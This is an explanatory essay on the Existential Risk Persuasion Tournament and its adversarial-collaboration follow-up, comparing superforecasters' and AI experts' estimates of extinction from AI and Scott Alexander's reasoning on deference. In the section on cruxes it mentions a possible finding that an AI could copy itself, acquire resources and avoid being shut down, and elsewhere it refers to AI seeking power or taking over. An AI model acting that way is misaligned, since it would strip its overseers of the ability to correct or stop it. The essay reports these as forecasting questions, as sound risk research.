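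Rosenberg and colleagues used the study to examine Alexander's suggestion that XPT participants had not had enough time to absorb unfamiliar arguments. They found "moderate evidence" against this kind of explanation, since both groups had worked for many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well. Karger went further and told Rodriguez he thought one could reject the idea. He said critics can always ask for more time, but he saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would agree after 1,000.

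The groups also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

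The average is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance, but the finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% otherwise. They could therefore expect to learn almost nothing from the question, even though one answer would raise their estimate tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that nobody should expect to find a single question that settles a large dispute, because people who knew of one would already disagree less.

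The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that differences in long-term expectations and general worldview explained more of the dispute than different expectations for the years before 2030.

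### What the follow-up means for McCluskey's criticisms

McCluskey's guess about the power of AI has some support in the XPT. Superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100, while domain experts gave 25%. When FRI asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. That increase closes nearly half of the gap with the experts' 3% when measured by ratios, and about a quarter when measured in percentage points. This comparison overstates the support for the guess, though, because the experts' estimate would presumably rise under the same assumption.

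In the follow-up, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. This seems at first to contradict Alexander, but the two groups disagreed about what would come next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

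McCluskey was probably wrong if he meant that sceptics doubted AI would match most human thinking this century, but he may well have been right if he meant that they doubted it would far exceed human ability or gain control of the world. The 405-year difference is uncertain because, as a reader of FRI's summary pointed out, the question was unclear about whether people who followed the advice of trustworthy AIs would count as displaced. The sceptics in the follow-up also answered after the release of GPT-4, so they may have expected more from AI than the superforecasters did in 2022.

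The two groups disagreed less about the next 1,000 years. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in that period at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. Much of the dispute over the risk by 2100 was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, which is close to the cruxes McCluskey had wanted to discuss.

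His remedy of fewer questions and deeper debate was less successful. FRI limited the discussion to AI, guided it and offered video calls, but the sceptics still hardly changed their views. The better format helped both sides identify where they disagreed but did not resolve the disagreement. This makes it less likely that fatigue and poor organisation were the main reasons for the stalemate in the XPT, though they surely made the discussion worse.

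The study cannot rule out the remedy, because it had only 22 participants, whom FRI chose for their strong disagreement. People with moderate views might have changed their minds more. FRI also had no comparison group working in the old format, and the concerned participants' 31 hours came to only about four a week. Participants in adversarial collaborations often change their views little anyway. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can often test their theories with a joint experiment, but the people arguing about 2100 could not.

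The follow-up also does not show whether confirmation-seeking or different starting assumptions kept the groups from agreeing. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the reason was more likely to be that peers would be responding to new information than social pressure, but they could not separate the two. Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030, and the participants have already recorded how much each answer should change their views. FRI could then ask the same people again and see whether their views change as much as they said they would.

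## What the gap between experts and superforecasters shows

After the debate, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Alexander spends most of his post trying to decide how far to believe each group. His own estimate was 33%, 11 times the AI experts' median and 87 times the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance. The 1% figure that people sometimes cite was their forecast for extinction from any cause, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Their AI forecast reached 1% only when FRI asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070.

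### Alexander's argument

Alexander began with the usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. Experts may have incentives to misstate their beliefs, or they may know their subject but be poor at statistics and prediction. The XPT seemed to him almost designed to remove these excuses, because it included people with a proven record of prediction, rewarded accuracy and combined the answers carefully. He wrote that his usual arguments had been "stripped away", and asked whether he was now forced to move his own estimate towards the panel's.

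A refusal would make him resemble people he discussed who are confident that the experts are wrong: the airline passenger who thinks he could fly the plane better than the pilot, and people who deny the moon landings.

Alexander's answer depends on what updating involves. On the inside-view theory, people go by what seems right to them after considering the evidence. If Alexander reads the results and 33% still seems right, nobody can make him find another number convincing. On the outside-view theory, he should set that feeling aside and ask how often people who disagree with such a panel turn out to be right. The problem with the inside view is that moon-landing deniers could use it to justify their belief, since their feelings don't change either. But anyone who applied the outside view strictly would have to give up almost every unusual opinion, including the correct ones.

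As a compromise, Alexander considers acting on the outside view but keeping his inside-view estimate unchanged, so that other people do not count the same evidence twice. Suppose he moved halfway from 33% to the experts' 3% and announced 18%. A reader who averaged that with the experts' figure would get 10.5%, whereas the average of the two original estimates is 18%.

Even "halfway" is ambiguous. The midpoint between 33% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 17% if one averages the percentages, but only about 4% if one averages the log odds. Two people could therefore give the panel the same weight and still reach estimates that differ fourfold. One of Alexander's readers thought he had changed his estimate by about the right amount, while another wanted a much bigger change.

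### Were the participants new to the subject?

Alexander discounted the result mainly because he suspected that many participants were new to the arguments. He thought these might include some of the AI experts, who could have been people who build robot arms. He also took the sceptics less seriously after hearing their arguments, because he had already rejected the same ones elsewhere.

Some evidence supports Alexander's suspicion about the experts. A participant who spoke to AI specialists at a conference during the tournament heard one of them say that people would simply turn off a system that caused problems. Someone can be good at building AI without having thought much about losing control of it. But one of Alexander's readers replied that the basic argument is simple enough for a child to understand, and that the participants had probably met it in books or films and found it implausible.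 FRI's later adversarial collaboration also found moderate evidence against the idea that sceptics only needed more time.

The forecasts on other risks are a bigger problem for Alexander's explanation. Superforecasters also gave extinction through nuclear war about one-seventh the probability that experts did, and people have discussed nuclear war in public since 1945. Unfamiliarity with AI cannot explain that gap. A general difference in how the two groups think about unprecedented disasters could explain both gaps, although unfamiliarity may still have widened the AI gap.

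Alexander's complaint about weak arguments could excuse almost any belief, since moon-landing deniers also think the other side argues badly. He needs a check that does not depend on his own opinion of the arguments. His readers suggested asking whether the experts have a record of success at the task. Pilots land planes safely every day, while professional stock-pickers know a lot about companies but seldom beat the market. Nobody in the XPT had a record like a pilot's, because nobody has practice at forecasting extinction. This weakens both the case for deferring to the panel and the case for Alexander's 33%, since he has no practice either.

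Generalists may also know more about the question than Alexander allowed. Whether AI kills everyone depends partly on how governments regulate it, how rival states behave and how quickly institutions hand over control, and superforecasters earned their reputation partly by predicting politics. But they usually begin with base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened, and few past events resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected sets of events that an AI takeover might resemble, but called the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgement. Forecasters will start with a low estimate if they compare AI with earlier technologies and a high one if they compare it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and skill with base rates does not help them choose between the two.

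### Who joined each panel

The experts had closer ties than the superforecasters to the people who worry most about existential risk. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had worked on existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year, compared with 11%. People who believe a danger is large are more likely to make it their career, and some then depend on it for their income. The AI experts' median is therefore probably higher than that of AI researchers in general. But some of the experts may have become worried because they studied the evidence, and meetup attendance does not show whether the worry or the study came first.

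This bias makes Alexander's position harder to defend. At least two participants found the tournament through his newsletter. One of them, a software engineer who assumed FRI had counted him as an expert, put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. If FRI recruited heavily among people who already worried about AI and their median was only 3%, then 33% was unusual even for a sympathetic panel.

The nuclear forecasts suggest that the experts were not just repeating the opinions of effective altruists. In a table that people in the movement often cite, Toby Ord gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. The XPT's nuclear experts gave it a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100, though extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. But the nuclear experts may have had fewer ties to the movement than the AI experts did.

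Superforecasters are also more likely to be people who expect tomorrow to be much like today, because such people tend to do well on short-run questions. That expectation will mislead them if AI changes the world abruptly. Some participants doubted the quality of the panel. One, who understood that FRI had classed him as a superforecaster, said he wasn't really one. He also remembered a teammate who thought an existential catastrophe was impossible unless God decided to end the world. A few odd members would hardly affect the median forecast of 88 people, but a shared expectation of continuity could lower it a lot.

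Another of Alexander's readers thought the superforecasters' estimates might be lower because they considered all the dangers together, and humanity can only go extinct once. But this effect is far too small to matter. If other dangers had a 3% chance of ending humanity first, a 3% forecast for AI would fall only to about 2.9%.

### The 5,000-survivor threshold

One superforecaster argued that high estimates were not justified under the XPT's definition of extinction, which allowed up to 5,000 survivors, because an AI would have to find nomads in the desert, islanders in the Pacific and billionaires in bunkers. A disaster that left 100,000 survivors by 2100 would not count, even if their descendants died out later.

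The threshold helps explain why both groups gave low figures. Dividing each group's median for extinction from AI by its median for catastrophe from AI shows roughly how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 25% for the experts (3% divided by 12%) and 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% divided by 2.13%).

These shares are fairly close, so the threshold explains little of the gap. The experts' forecast for catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and moving from catastrophe to extinction increases that ratio by a factor of only 1.4, to about eight. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction.

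The definition also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world, which matters when comparing XPT forecasts with Alexander's. In his 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way. Together these come to 44%, more than half of which the XPT's extinction question would not count.

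### How precise are the medians?

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI is much less certain than the superforecasters', because only 29 experts answered the question, compared with 88 superforecasters. If each group were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the experts' median would run from about their ninth-lowest answer to their ninth-highest, which covers nearly half of the group. The interval for the superforecasters would run from about their 35th-lowest answer to their 35th-highest, which covers less than a quarter.

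Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference between experts and superforecasters. A reader of the full report noted that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the confidence interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times the lower end for most of the experts. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%, so the two intervals could meet at about 2% but not overlap. The interval for the AI experts alone would be wider, because there were fewer of them.

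The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, reviewed the working paper, and its evaluators asked for more statistical measures and inference. It later had the AI model Claude compare the working paper with Karger and colleagues' 2025 article. According to Claude, some changes seemed to reflect the reviews, but the article did not add the requested statistics. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude could be mistaken, or that the changes might not be warranted. The request was reasonable for a panel of 29, but the larger problem is how the panel was recruited. Better statistics would show only how much the median might vary among people recruited in the same way.

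### The forecasts that have resolved

Of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four concerned AI's performance on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

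| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. Someone who had trusted the groups equally on this question should now trust the experts more, because each of the four results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The results all depended on how quickly the same kind of AI improved, so together they are much weaker evidence than the combined ratio of about 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

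The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their success on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

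The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Success on such questions is weak evidence of who would recognise a sharp break with the past.

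The group's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individual participants, so a typical participant would have done better by adopting the group's estimates. This supports Alexander's worry about trusting himself over a panel. But even the medians did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it has not. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The questions that resolve in 2030 will offer another test. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

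### From AI progress to extinction

Since the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, it is tempting to conclude that they were wrong about extinction too. But a forecast of extinction from advanced AI has two parts, the chance that such AI arrives in time and the chance that it kills everyone if it does:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI) × P(extinction if advanced AI arrives)

The resolved questions bear mainly on P(advanced AI). For a change in that number alone to raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 3%, it would have to rise about eightfold, which is possible only if it started at about 13% or less. But the superforecasters had already given a 50% chance that advanced AI, as FRI defined it, would exist by 2060, and certainty would only double that. Their answer to the question that assumed AGI by 2070 was only 1%, which also suggests a limited effect.

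Faster progress could also raise the chance that advanced AI, if it arrives, causes extinction, because people would have less time to make it safe. A group that misjudged how quickly AI would improve may also have misjudged how dangerous it would become. Both points are reasons to give the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less weight, but neither supports any particular higher number.

Faster progress in AI can even make someone less worried about it. The software engineer who had estimated 3% was shocked by what ChatGPT could do, yet he lowered his estimate to between 2% and 2.5% because he had concluded from language models that a capable AI need not have dangerous goals of its own. Others saw the same progress and became more afraid. Benchmark scores cannot settle this disagreement about what the new systems imply about the dangers of AI.

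### The later debate on deference

One of Alexander's readers gave a more careful reason for disagreeing with the experts. The reader argued that over the previous decade, experts had steadily moved their forecasts of AGI earlier and raised their estimates of how likely it was to end in disaster. If people can predict which way the experts will move next, the experts have not yet taken all the evidence into account, and it makes sense to move before they do. The resolved forecasts support this argument for the pace of AI, but the XPT does not support it for extinction, since the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament and the concerned participants in the follow-up also lowered their estimates.

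In a later forum discussion, another writer argued that people should usually state their own inside view, even if that makes their statements less accurate on average, because a group in which everyone adjusts to everyone else produces fewer new ideas and spreads mistakes more easily. The writer added that anyone inclined to defer to superforecasters on AI should first talk to one and see whether the arguments are sound. This is good advice about what to say in public, and it resembles Alexander's compromise. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because a person who finds the superforecaster's arguments weak still has to decide how far to trust that impression.

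Alexander still defers to some people, but not mainly to superforecasters. In *My AI Opinions*, he largely adopts the timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he has worked with, and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. He chose the later of the group's estimates, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". On safety, he gives the view of most alignment specialists about as much weight as the views of ordinary AI experts, the public and common sense combined.

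Alexander now puts the overall chance of doom at about 20%, down from 33%. He lowered his estimate partly because of the tournament and partly because of evidence about AI itself, including how friendly language models have turned out to be. He admits that he may be too attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.
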